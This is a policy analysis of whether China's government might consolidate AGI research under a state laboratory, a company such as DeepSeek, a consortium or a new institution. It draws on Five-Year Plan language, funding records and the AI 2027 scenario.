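In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Georgetown University researchers Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) instead argue, mainly from evidence about institutions, that China's leading state-funded institutes are looking for routes to AGI besides large language models. Their main example is Wuhan, an inland industrial city where two groups from Beijing are testing their ideas.

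The Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads one group. In May 2021 it announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" with Huawei and a Wuhan development zone. Its main product is Zidong Taichu, a model with a claimed 100 billion parameters that handles text, images and other data.

Peking University leads the other group, whose chief scientist is BIGAI's director, Song-Chun Zhu. The group has built a "large-scale social simulator", which combines data about individuals, groups and public services into a three-dimensional virtual society. Software agents with built-in values interact in it. Officials could use the simulator to monitor how people move through a city or to test a policy before adopting it. Zhu's larger theory, known as embodiment, is that AI must act in an environment to become generally intelligent. It would learn by exploring, guided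 by its values, instead of by reading huge amounts of text. BIGAI calls this approach "small data, big tasks".

These institutions are strong evidence that the state funds work it calls AGI research. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main research funder, also issued a guide to AGI research that covers simulations with many agents. Hannas, Chang and Chou treat this as confirmation that the state backs the social simulator. But the passage they quote does not mention Wuhan, so it shows support for that kind of research, not for that project.

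The work is much less certain to lead to AGI. The simulator may be only a planning tool, and its developers' descriptions include no test of general intelligence. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, had 400 petaflops in September 2024 and served about 300 companies. At 35 per cent utilisation, it would take nearly four years to complete a training run like the Qwen3.8-Max example in the section on computing power. This shortage of computing power matters less if Zhu's method works with little data, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

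The Wuhan projects also count against the idea of one central programme. Hannas, Chang and Chou describe two large blocs of state-funded AGI researchers, with different leaders and methods. A third approach appears in the Five-Year Plan's entry on brain science, which includes a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (Euclera's translation). "Build" is firmer than "explore", but this promise is separate from the plan's entry on AI research, which concentrates on chips, software, model design and data.

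### Who would lead a national programme

Under the Five-Year Plan, national laboratories are to lead major national research tasks and try new ways of organising research. The government wants a "mission-driven, task-oriented" system with national laboratories at its centre and national key laboratories in support. A central AGI programme would fit this description easily. Peng Cheng Laboratory and probably Shanghai AI Laboratory have the status to take part as national laboratories. BAAI has less to gain, because the government plans only to encourage and regulate new-type institutions like it.

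The next chapter gives companies a similar role, with more say in national decisions about science and more national research tasks. A company that leads a task would have more freedom to choose the technology, select its partners and divide the money, which are some of the main powers an anchor would need. The draft also supports capable private companies in leading major national technology tasks and promises them more access to state research facilities. Alibaba could therefore lead a national programme under this policy as readily as a state laboratory could.

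The plan uses much stronger language where it seeks an all-out effort. It calls for "unconventional measures" in fields such as chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biological manufacturing. AGI is not on the list, though the words "such priorities as" leave room for additions, and better chips would help anyone trying to build it. Even in these fields, the government intends to use open competitions and "race-track" selection, in which several teams work on the same problem. It may therefore prefer to keep rival teams in an AGI programme too, at least until one is clearly ahead.

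The closest reference to infrastructure for a single project is a phrase in the chapter on computing power, 论证建设超大规模智算集群, which commits the government to study whether to build very large AI computing clusters. It does not commit the government to build them or specify who would use them. The same chapter calls for computing facilities to be run commercially and for the government to buy computing services. A decision to build such a cluster and reserve it for one team would be much better evidence of a central project than the clause about AGI.

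### Applications first

The 2021–2025 Five-Year Plan treated AI mainly as a field of advanced scientific research, according to AI Safety in China. The new plan mentions AGI but focuses more on productive use. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that Beijing prioritizes practical applications. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a MERICS article written before the new plan was adopted, Arcesati expected the plan's main themes to be self-reliance and the spread of AI.

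Officials have since described their priorities in the same way. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, said that practical use should drive technical innovation over the next five years. According to Xinhua's review of AI in November, the commission will focus first on mining, work at heights and disaster rescue. It will also keep building national test centres for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. This work needs reliable robots and specialised software more than it needs AGI.

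The planning agency is responsible for the economy, though, so its interest in applications is unsurprising. An AGI programme would fit better under the science ministry. At a press conference in March 2026, the science minister, Yin Hejun, mentioned AI only briefly, as one of several frontier technologies that need stronger research.

Chinese developers do not all treat AGI as urgent either. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in his part of the report with colleagues that the companies and laboratories he met in July 2026 define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has sounded much more ambitious, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the final goal. Neither account shows what the central leadership wants, because developers can have their own aims.

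Whether Beijing wants a single AGI project depends largely on how its leaders think about AGI. If they expect software to become gradually more useful, they can let companies compete and spread the results through the economy. If they believe the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage, they will have a much stronger reason to put the best researchers and chips in one place. The public documents fit the gradual view better, but leaders could change their minds quickly after a foreign breakthrough.

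### What secrecy could hide

Neither the plan's chapters on science and AI nor Xinhua's review of November 2026 mentions a central AGI laboratory, a task force to build AGI or a state-ordered merger of developers. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the plan sets broad policy, the review covers a single month, and the state would not announce a secret programme in either.

The early stages of a single project would be the easiest to hide. A small committee could choose a technical plan, set aside money and decide which companies to involve with little public trace. Even the developers might not know. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced Chinese models, after talks with large technology companies. At about the same time, laboratory leaders told Graylin that they felt no pressure to stop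 publishing their weights. He suggests that they may not have been told, that officials may disagree, or that the proposed controls may be narrower than a general ban on open weights.

A large training run would be harder to conceal, because it would push other users off a shared machine such as Sugon 8000 for weeks or months. A military computer would avoid this problem. A site that already does some defence work, such as the Wuhan Supercomputing Center, might also avoid it if the run was small enough to pass as routine.

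The state would also struggle to hide the transfer of well-known researchers. DeepSeek's 31 regular contributors were all still listed on its V4 paper in April 2026, but a later transfer might not become apparent until the company's next major report.

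## Is the state buying into private AI companies instead?

State investors have bought into DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, but they have little control over DeepSeek. They supplied about 27 per cent of its second funding round in autumn 2026 and received less than 5 per cent of the company, apparently without voting rights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still runs it. So far, the state seems to have invested in a private company that was already successful rather than created a state champion.

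### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek refused outside capital for years and relied on High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. It sought outside investment in 2026 to pay for computing power and better staff benefits, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. In May, etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家大基金據報洽談領投DeepSeek首輪融資，估值或達450億美元* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the state's semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, was in talks to lead the first funding round. But *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money.

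| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | June 2026 | Autumn 2026, registered 17 November |
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (10 billion each), China Mobile and CITIC Securities (8 billion each) |
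| State investors' share | 2 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Outside investors with votes | National AI fund only | None known |

Most of these figures come from company registrations, investors' stock exchange filings and unnamed sources, because DeepSeek says little about its finances. For the first valuation, the lower figure fits the records better than the 400 billion yuan given in some reports. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies a value of about 351 billion. The second valuation is also uncertain, and 世界新聞網's *中國AI行業最大單輪融資 促DeepSeek梁文鋒身價飆550億美元* gives 607.8 billion.

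The central government's 60-billion-yuan National AI fund took part in DeepSeek's first funding round. 證券時報's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that the company register showed its stake as 0.28 per cent in July. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, that stake cost about 980 million yuan, close to the US$150 million reported in Turkmenistan Live's *DeepSeek стал самым дорогим ИИ-стартапом Китая* (2026). The investment used less than 2 per cent of the fund's money and accounts for nearly all of the state's reported 2 per cent share of the round.

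DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan in its second funding round, then increased the target to 80 billion, and finally raised more than 100 billion (The Straits Times, in *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*).

### What 27 per cent of the money bought

The 27 per cent figure comes from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as cited in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. It can be checked against the company register. The new investors joined Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that holds the DeepSeek shares, and *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (Yang, 2026) lists each partner's contribution.

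| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership |
|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% |
| Two vehicles of the investment bank CICC | 1.91% |
| Total | 24.9% |

Adding a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC brings the total to 26.5 per cent. The reported 27 per cent is therefore about right, though the figure depends on which companies count as state investors.

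A post-money valuation is what investors think a company is worth once it has their money. The state investors' share of DeepSeek is their contribution divided by that valuation:

(0.27 × 105.5 billion) / 615.5 billion = 28.5 / 615.5 ≈ 4.6 per cent.

The state investors paid 28.5 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion) for a small stake in a company valued at about $92 billion. The National AI fund's older stake brings the state's visible share to just under 5 per cent. The new stake cost nearly three times what Beijing's science commission planned to spend in total in 2026, including its support for BAAI.

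The true state share may be higher, because private funds can invest public money too. State banks, for example, hold small indirect stakes in DeepSeek through a national environmental fund. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors made more than 90 per cent of the capital commitments to Chinese private equity tracked by one data provider in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. These figures cover money promised to funds, so they are not directly comparable with the 27 per cent. But they suggest that state money is normal in a large Chinese funding round and can be explained without a special plan for DeepSeek.

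### How Liang keeps control

Before the first round, Liang controlled all of DeepSeek's votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. Estimates of his economic share ranged from 84 to nearly 90 per cent. The two rounds increased the company's registered capital from 15 million to 19.92 million yuan, so the original shares now make up 75.3 per cent of the total. If Liang started with 89.5 per cent, he now has

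0.895 × 0.753 ≈ 67.4 per cent.

ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* gives the same result. Chinese company law normally requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's charter or approve a merger, so Liang could probably do either with his own shares alone.

Liang also controls the votes of most investors. In the first round, outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years (The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*). The second round used a similar partnership, whose managing partner is a company that Liang 99 per cent owns. That company makes the partnership's decisions, while Tencent, China Mobile and the other investors share in any profit.

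The National AI fund was the only known exception. It bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and can sell them at any time. But unless it has bought more since, the second round reduced its stake to about 0.23 per cent, far too little to affect a vote that matters to Liang.

Yang reports that DeepSeek screened the other investors, gave them little information and left them almost no room to negotiate. Some state investors stayed out because their own rules barred them from investing through such a structure. The state companies that did invest accepted the same kind of arrangement as private ones.

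Liang's control affects DeepSeek's research as well as its finances. He told investors that the company wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent, according to Jiang. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026* reports that he also promised to keep publishing open models while pursuing AGI. On present terms, neither state nor private shareholders can outvote him if they want different priorities.

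### What a small stake is good for

Any direct shareholder in a Chinese limited company, however small its stake, can read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the financial reports, and can ask to inspect the accounts. The National AI fund can therefore probably learn more about DeepSeek's spending than China Mobile can, even though China Mobile invested about eight times as much. Neither investor gets a general right to see unpublished research or the model's training code.

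A small shareholder can also negotiate special rights. In 2021 an investor linked to China's internet regulator took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Such rights would be in a company's charter or a private agreement. ITHome's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* reports that DeepSeek filed charter documents on 24 November 2026 but does not describe their terms. There is no public evidence that the National AI fund has a director at DeepSeek or a veto over its decisions.

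The stake may be most useful as a signal, since a bank, a chip supplier or a city government may be more willing to deal with a company when the central government's fund is a shareholder. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences writes in an article on BCCCI that state investors increasingly bring computing power, data and industrial connections as well as capital. China Mobile and China Telecom both run large data centres and could offer DeepSeek computing power, but neither is known to have promised it any in return for shares. Tencent and CATL joined the same first round as the National AI fund, so it is hard to tell whether the fund's presence attracted anyone.

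### Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba

Moonshot has taken money from more levels of government than DeepSeek has. Its new shareholders in May 2026 included Beijing's AI industry fund and China Mobile (Yicai Global, 2026), as well as a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group, which the city of Shanghai owns (Cheng, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, 2026). The venture arm of Meituan, a private food delivery company, led that funding round. In July, Bianews's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported that a vehicle of the national social security fund had also become a shareholder.

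The National AI fund joined them that summer. Min (2026) reports in *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* that the fund was a main investor when Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. The size of its stake is not public. As an illustration, if the fund had supplied a fifth of the money, it would own about 2 per cent of Moonshot.

State investment in Zhipu is older and more local. A state-backed fund in Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025, and Zhipu said it would use the money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding province (HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*). A state-backed investor from Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district had joined the previous round. Cities thus use shares in companies much as they use laboratories, to bring AI work and the credit for it to their area.

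Alibaba is a large listed company and does not need a state investor. Public funds can buy its shares on the stock market, but the state has no known large holding in the parent company. In 2023 an investor linked to the internet regulator reportedly took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. That could help officials supervise online content, but it gave them no stake in the Qwen team.

The National AI fund seems to be backing several companies rather than choosing one winner. Besides DeepSeek and Moonshot, it has agreed to invest in Kling, Kuaishou's video-generation business (TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026)). At a press conference in October, an industry ministry official said the fund had backed a number of good projects, but did not name them or say how much it had spent (战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026)).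 Its full portfolio could therefore look different. China Mobile also owns shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot. An investor with stakes in two rivals can profit from either and might one day encourage them to cooperate, but cooperation would fall far short of a merger.

### A state champion, or a popular investment?

The best evidence that DeepSeek is becoming a state champion is that the state's share of the money grew from 2 to 27 per cent in a few months. The new investors are also powerful: two national telecom operators, an insurer and two of the country's main investment banks. CITIC Securities is both a shareholder and the bank preparing DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai. In a state newspaper article about Moonshot and its rivals, Cheng presents such investments as part of a national drive for technological self-sufficiency.

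The prices and terms suggest that the state was not trying to build a national champion. State investors paid about 1 billion yuan when DeepSeek was worth 350 billion, and 28.5 billion yuan when it was worth 615.5 billion. A government trying to build a champion would have gained more influence, and far more shares for its money, by investing before R1 made the company famous. Most of the state money arrived after private investors had shown that they would pay. Fortune (2026) notes that state capital leads some of the biggest Chinese AI rounds, with private investors alongside. At DeepSeek, however, Liang led the first round, and Tencent and CATL were the largest investors in the second.

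The purchases also make sense as ordinary investments. The National AI fund's shares rose in value by nearly half between the first round and the start of the second. State companies may have wanted similar profits, political credit or both. Yang reports that many investors bought in partly to support Chinese models, and managers of state companies can act on the leadership's priorities without being ordered to. The commercial and political explanations therefore overlap, and shareholding records aren't enough to tell them apart.

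It would be a clearer sign of a champion if the National AI fund greatly increased its stake in DeepSeek or appointed a director, if state data centres reserved large clusters for the company, or if ministries gave it national research tasks that they denied to its rivals. No such step was publicly known at the end of November 2026.

The size of the state's stake is a poor measure of its power over DeepSeek, because officials can delay or refuse approvals the company needs even if the state owns no shares. DeepSeek needs approval from the stock exchange and the securities regulator to list in Shanghai, and it needed the government's permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

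## Could the state laboratories anchor a consolidated effort?

None of the four laboratories could lead a national AGI project today. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, but it would need experienced researchers from private companies, a large computing cluster of its own and authority over other developers. Only the central government could provide all three. If the government wanted a single project quickly, it would do better to put a company such as DeepSeek in charge and have the laboratories supply computing power, testing and scientific data. A new central institution might eventually lead such a project better, but it would probably need two or three years before its first large training run.

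An anchor needs capable models, computing power, researchers, money and authority over other developers. The table compares four arrangements on these points. The times are rough estimates of the period between the decision to consolidate and the start of a frontier training run.

| Arrangement | Models | Computing power | Researchers | Money | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory leads | Behind the companies | Needs a reserved state cluster | Few with frontier experience | City budget, needs central funds | Needs a central order | About a year |
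| The laboratories form a consortium | Behind the companies | Large but scattered | Many, mostly in other specialities | Several separate budgets | None over companies | Two years or more, if ever |
| A company leads | Strongest | Large, but partly abroad | Strongest | Private capital and state investors | Needs a central order | A few months |
| The centre founds a new institution | None at first | Whatever the state assigns | Whoever the state transfers | Central budget | Could have it from the start | Two to three years |

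### The case for a laboratory

The central leadership has good reasons to trust the laboratories. Gao Wen, the head of Peng Cheng Laboratory, once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, according to *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate published in early 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. A laboratory's sponsors should also be able to change its research plan without negotiating with investors, whereas changing DeepSeek's plan would require the agreement of Liang Wenfeng, who controls the company.

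A state laboratory has no shareholders and few customers to lose, so it could spend three years on a secret model that it never sold. Private developers would find this much harder, because Chinese customers pay little for text models and a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from abroad, as Graylin and colleagues report.

Peng Cheng has used Huawei chips since 2019, and both it and BAAI are already on the US Entity List, so they would lose little further access to American technology by leading a state AGI project. Moonshot, which allegedly trains on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, could lose those chips as soon as Washington learned it was leading one.

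The state laboratories' openness weakens the security argument for building a national project around them. A government-backed institution could vet its staff and keep foreign investors out, but the present laboratories share researchers with universities, train outside doctoral students and publish most of their models. A secret project would have to end much of this. Companies would have to change too. The Cairo Review article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, so they may have little experience of classified work.

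### Why one laboratory would struggle to lead

Shanghai AI Laboratory would be the natural choice, because it is the only one of the four with a recent general-purpose model that competes with the companies' models. But it built its recent science models on Alibaba's Qwen, and Alibaba now keeps its best model private. To lead a national project, the laboratory would need people who had designed and pre-trained a frontier model themselves.

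It would also need a cluster that other users could not interrupt. Beijing's public platform could train a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max in about two months, but it mainly serves companies, and the city of Beijing would have to hand it over to a laboratory in Shanghai. Preparing the run would take longer than the run itself. Tang Jie's experienced group at Tsinghua took five months to prepare the main run for GLM-130B, which needed less than a fiftieth as much computation. For a laboratory that first has to hire the team, a year of preparation is a reasonable guess.

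If one city's laboratory led a national effort, other cities would resist. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory as the anchors of the AI industries in Beijing and Shanghai. Because these roles are local, Beijing's city leaders would see little benefit in making Shanghai's laboratory the national one. Companies would object even more strongly to taking technical direction from an institution whose general models are weaker than theirs.

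If the laboratory anchored a consolidated effort, its scientists would have to put general models ahead of chemistry and biology, where their own training has added the most. The laboratory would also give up its claim to be a neutral evaluator.

### A consortium would be easy to start

In a consortium, the laboratories would divide the work but keep their names, staff and sponsors. BAAI could build models that predict images and physical events, Shanghai AI Laboratory could work on science and safety testing, Peng Cheng could run the computing, and Zhejiang Lab could provide satellite data and scientific models. The central government could announce the consortium within months, and few people would object, because the laboratories would lose no jobs or buildings.

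Officials already use joint efforts widely. The National Data Administration has helped 106 industry consortia create datasets for AI, according to a December 2026 Bulgarian news report, 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. The Wuhan AGI work is also a joint effort, and Hannas and colleagues report plans to extend it nationwide.

In these examples, several organisations divide up work that they can do separately. A frontier model requires a single team to make thousands of linked decisions about data, design and training, and none of the four laboratories now has a team doing this for general language models. The consortium would have to bring in a company to do this central work, and that company would soon know more about the model than its partners did.

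China's AI megaproject is a discouraging precedent. The sceptic in the ChinaTalk debate estimates that spending on it was only US$300 million (about 2 billion yuan), divided among dozens of small research projects. That is a small fraction of the usual estimate for a Chinese megaproject. A later industry ministry programme that did mention AGI aimed for data centres with just 1,024 accelerators. When many institutions have a claim on the money, officials find it easier to give each of them a little than to fund one very large training run.

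A consortium would do the least damage if it failed, because the companies would continue as before and each laboratory would still have its own speciality. But because it would change so little, it would barely count as a national AGI project.

### A company in charge

A private developer could start soonest because it already has the models, the team and the software. The central government would have to reserve state clusters for the company and make its rivals share researchers or unpublished methods. The state laboratories would be useful in a supporting role. Peng Cheng knows where the country's idle chips are and how to use Huawei chips, while Shanghai AI Laboratory could test the model and supply the scientific text it has cleaned.

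DeepSeek, the leading company, may not need a state cluster. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to Live Trading News' *China's Coordinated Push in AI, Quantum Computing and Blockchain*. The report is third-hand and traces back to Bloomberg, so the number is uncertain. If it is right, DeepSeek would have enough chips for more than 19 full-size Atlas 950 systems, far more than any of the four laboratories is known to have. The company reportedly wants the chips for running its models, but the government could ask it to use some for training.

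The choice of company would cause the first dispute. DeepSeek has an unusually stable team but a founder who cannot be outvoted. Alibaba has more money and machines, but also foreign shareholders and a large business to protect. In ChinaTalk's July 2026 article *China's Mythos Moment*, one writer leaves Alibaba out of the leading group because he believes everyone good on the Qwen team has quit. Alibaba has since released two strong flagship models, so his claim was at least an exaggeration.

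Whichever company the government chose, the others would have reason to resist, because they would be giving their best ideas to a competitor that might later use them to take their customers. The chosen company might be reluctant too. Graylin writes that firms planning to expand abroad often refuse state investment because state ownership can be a liability there, and openly leading a national project would be a much bigger one.

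Four ChinaTalk writers imagine a limited version of this arrangement. In their scenario, Zhipu builds a model that finds software flaws as well as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release. The government keeps the full model for its own use, lets Zhipu sell a weakened one, and persuades other developers to give Zhipu some of their computing power. The writers put the chance that the state would keep such a model to itself at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. These are personal guesses about one model, and a full merger of developers would go much further.

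Irene Zhang, who gave the highest figure, thinks the government would absorb part of an existing company rather than build a secret laboratory from scratch. China has few leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. Officials might prefer people with fewer foreign ties but would have trouble finding enough of them. Her argument also counts against the state laboratories, whose trusted managers would be of little use without researchers who can build the model.

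### What happens in "AI 2027"

The best-known story of such a merger is fictional. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagine how AI might develop over the following years. China's leading developer is an invented company called DeepCent, though a note names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the country's strong AGI projects. The merger proceeds in four steps:

1. In mid-2026, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind the best American models. China's leader decides to nationalise AI research.
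2. The companies begin by sharing ideas. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres.
3. Over about a year, the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. They are to move to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with its own housing and a huge new data centre.
4. Almost half of China's AI computing power works for the group, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the site. By February 2027 the site has the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s.

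No state laboratory appears in this account of the merger. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that companies have the skills that matter, which fits the evidence on models. They also assume that the central government can gather people and chips within a year, without visible opposition from the cities that fund the laboratories. The new group does not seem to need a separate body to test its models or find it computing power.

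Kokotajlo and colleagues' estimate of China's hardware has held up fairly well. They expected the country to have the equivalent of 3 million H100s in mid-2026. The official total at the end of June was 2,185 exaflops. If the ministry measured 16-bit performance, that would equal about 2.2 million H100s, at about one petaflop each. The assumption about control looks much less realistic. In the scenario, DeepCent's group gets almost half of national capacity, whereas the government's trial platform could assign jobs to only about 7 per cent of it at the end of 2025.

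DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would have 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI rates each chip at about half an H100, so the site would have the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of what the fictional site has by February 2027.

Mid-2026 has passed with no public sign of nationalisation. That does not rule out the early stage of the story, since companies could exchange ideas without outsiders noticing. In the story, though, the companies are splitting up their work by the end of 2026, which would be harder to hide.

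### How analysts of China have answered

Analysts have mostly disputed the scenario's premise rather than its details. Some doubt that China's leaders want to race for AGI. A panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos broadly agreed that Beijing treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, describes the Chinese system as "managed pluralism", which suggests several developers working under state guidance.

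Matthew Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation comes closer to describing a consolidated effort. He sees Chinese AI policy as increasingly centralised and expects stricter official targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents, but he doesn't expect one company to absorb the others.

Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that their story begins when China's leader changes his mind, so his present views do not refute it. The Cairo Review article answers this better because it considers what Beijing would do after such a change. It argues that the government has less need to seize companies because it can already steer them through licences, data rules, public contracts and the supply of computing power. A company could also fall behind after a takeover, even with privileged access to state computers, if its best researchers left and the rest had to wait for official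 approval.

The article lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- One developer becomes indispensable but resists the government's guidance.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack or widespread unrest.
- A war or crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
- American developers cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's.
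- Developers use foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways Beijing will not accept.

A war or an American breakthrough would make speed the priority, which favours a company. A stubborn founder or heavy use of foreign data centres would give Beijing a reason to move work out of the companies, making a laboratory with Huawei machines more attractive. Leading developers reportedly already train abroad, so whether that prompts a move depends mainly on how much of it Beijing will tolerate.

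Even then, according to the article, the government would probably start with stricter licensing, guaranteed access to models, control over computing power, and partnerships between companies and national laboratories. Peng Cheng, and probably Shanghai AI Laboratory, could therefore join a more centralised effort early, as partners rather than leaders.

### A new institution

The central government could found a new institution instead of choosing between existing laboratories and companies. It could give the institution a central budget, a reserved computing cluster and the right to recruit from any organization. A new state company, Comac, ran one of China's earlier megaprojects, the C919 airliner.

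In a more recent example from data policy, the central government has created China National Data Group, a state company that will bring together data now held by separate regions and industries. State telecom operators and power utilities back the company, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. Its headquarters are in Xiong'an, a new district about 100 kilometres from Beijing. A new AGI institution could also use a site outside the rival cities, so that none of them appeared to have won.

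Founding the institution would be easier than staffing and equipping it. Unlike data, a research team may not stay useful when it changes owners. Zhejiang Lab took almost four years to reach a reported staff of more than 2,000. An AGI institution could begin with a few dozen experienced people, so it might be ready sooner, but it would also need a computing cluster. In June 2026, about a year and a half after Peng Cheng had hoped to unveil its Cloud Brain III cluster, there was public evidence for only part of it. A realistic guess is therefore that the institution would need two to three years to be ready, unless the state takes over a working cluster.

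Every existing developer would lose something in a consolidation. Companies would lose the researchers they depend on, and cities would lose chips and prestige. Another risk is that a new institution could end up like BIGAI, which began as a new home for AGI research and became one more institute with its own method. To consolidate anything, the new institution would have to take people and machines from existing institutions as well as add its own.

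A national AGI project would be well suited to secrecy. ChinaTalk reports that some scientists on the "two bombs, one satellite" programme could not speak about it for decades, and that Mao's government built secret towns in remote regions for defence factories. Zhang thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory, because outsiders cannot tell which chips are inside a data centre or how heavily they are used.

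Consolidation would also make the country's research less varied. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes China's state-sponsored AGI research as a diversified portfolio and contrasts it with the danger of a "monoculture" built on a single method. If a new institution took most of the money and chips and then found that larger language models were not enough to reach AGI, China would have fewer alternatives ready.

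### Could orders close the gap?

Supporters of the laboratories can reply that today's gap in models matters little, because the state could reassign people and chips. Moving 50 of the best engineers from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to Shanghai AI Laboratory would give it the experience it lacks, and the central government could reserve Sugon 8000 for them.

If engineers were transferred into a state laboratory, its past models would not show what it could do with unlimited support. But the transfer would also remove most of the reason to choose a laboratory. The engineers would bring the methods and make the main technical decisions. The laboratory would contribute a building, trusted managers and a legal employer, which a new institution could also provide. Its own researchers might resent taking orders from the newcomers.

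Officials could consolidate computing power more easily than staff. They can cancel other users' jobs on a cluster and give one team all of it without moving any hardware. They can also order engineers to change employers, but they can't make a new team work well together.

The merged team would also lose time while it moved and agreed on a common design. Suppose separate companies make one month of progress each month. A merger stops all progress for *m* months, after which the combined team works *r* times as fast as the companies would have. The team catches up with where the companies would have been after

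t = r × m / (r − 1) months.

If the merger halts progress for six months and then raises the pace by a quarter, the team needs 30 months to break even, counting the halt. If it raises the pace by half, the team needs 18 months, and if it doubles the pace, 12. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a merger is riskier when time is short. Leaders who think AGI is a year away have the strongest motive to combine their developers, but they also have the least time to recover from the disruption. They could reduce the loss by leaving one strong team where it is and sending it more chips, which again favours a company.

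A state laboratory would have a better chance of anchoring a consolidated effort if the leadership expected the work to take a long time and distrusted company founders. Instead of relying on a sudden transfer by order, the laboratory could then recruit slowly, build its own base models and learn to use domestic chips, but its present lag would matter for years.

### Signs to watch

The ChinaTalk debate ended with two signs that would mark a change in China's approach: radical centralisation of resources by the government or major investors, and a different tone in official statements. Those signs would indicate a national project of some kind. Where people moved, which machines were reserved and how publishing changed would help show which arrangement Beijing had chosen.

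| Arrangement | Personnel | Computing power | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory leads | Company engineers take full-time posts at one laboratory | One laboratory gets a large cluster to itself for months | That laboratory stops publishing weights while companies continue |
| The laboratories form a consortium | Researchers add second posts but keep their old jobs | Each laboratory gets time on several clusters | Joint papers and open models continue |
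| A company leads | Rivals' researchers join one company | State data centres reserve capacity for it | The company stops publishing its best models |
| The centre founds a new institution | Researchers leave several employers at about the same time | A guarded new site opens, or a shared cluster suddenly turns users away | Well-known names disappear from new papers |

Most of these signs can also have ordinary causes. Second appointments are already common, researchers change jobs for better pay, and a company may reserve thousands of chips to serve its customers. An order reassigning staff full-time would be much stronger evidence of a consolidated effort if it covered several rival companies and a large cluster became unavailable at about the same time.

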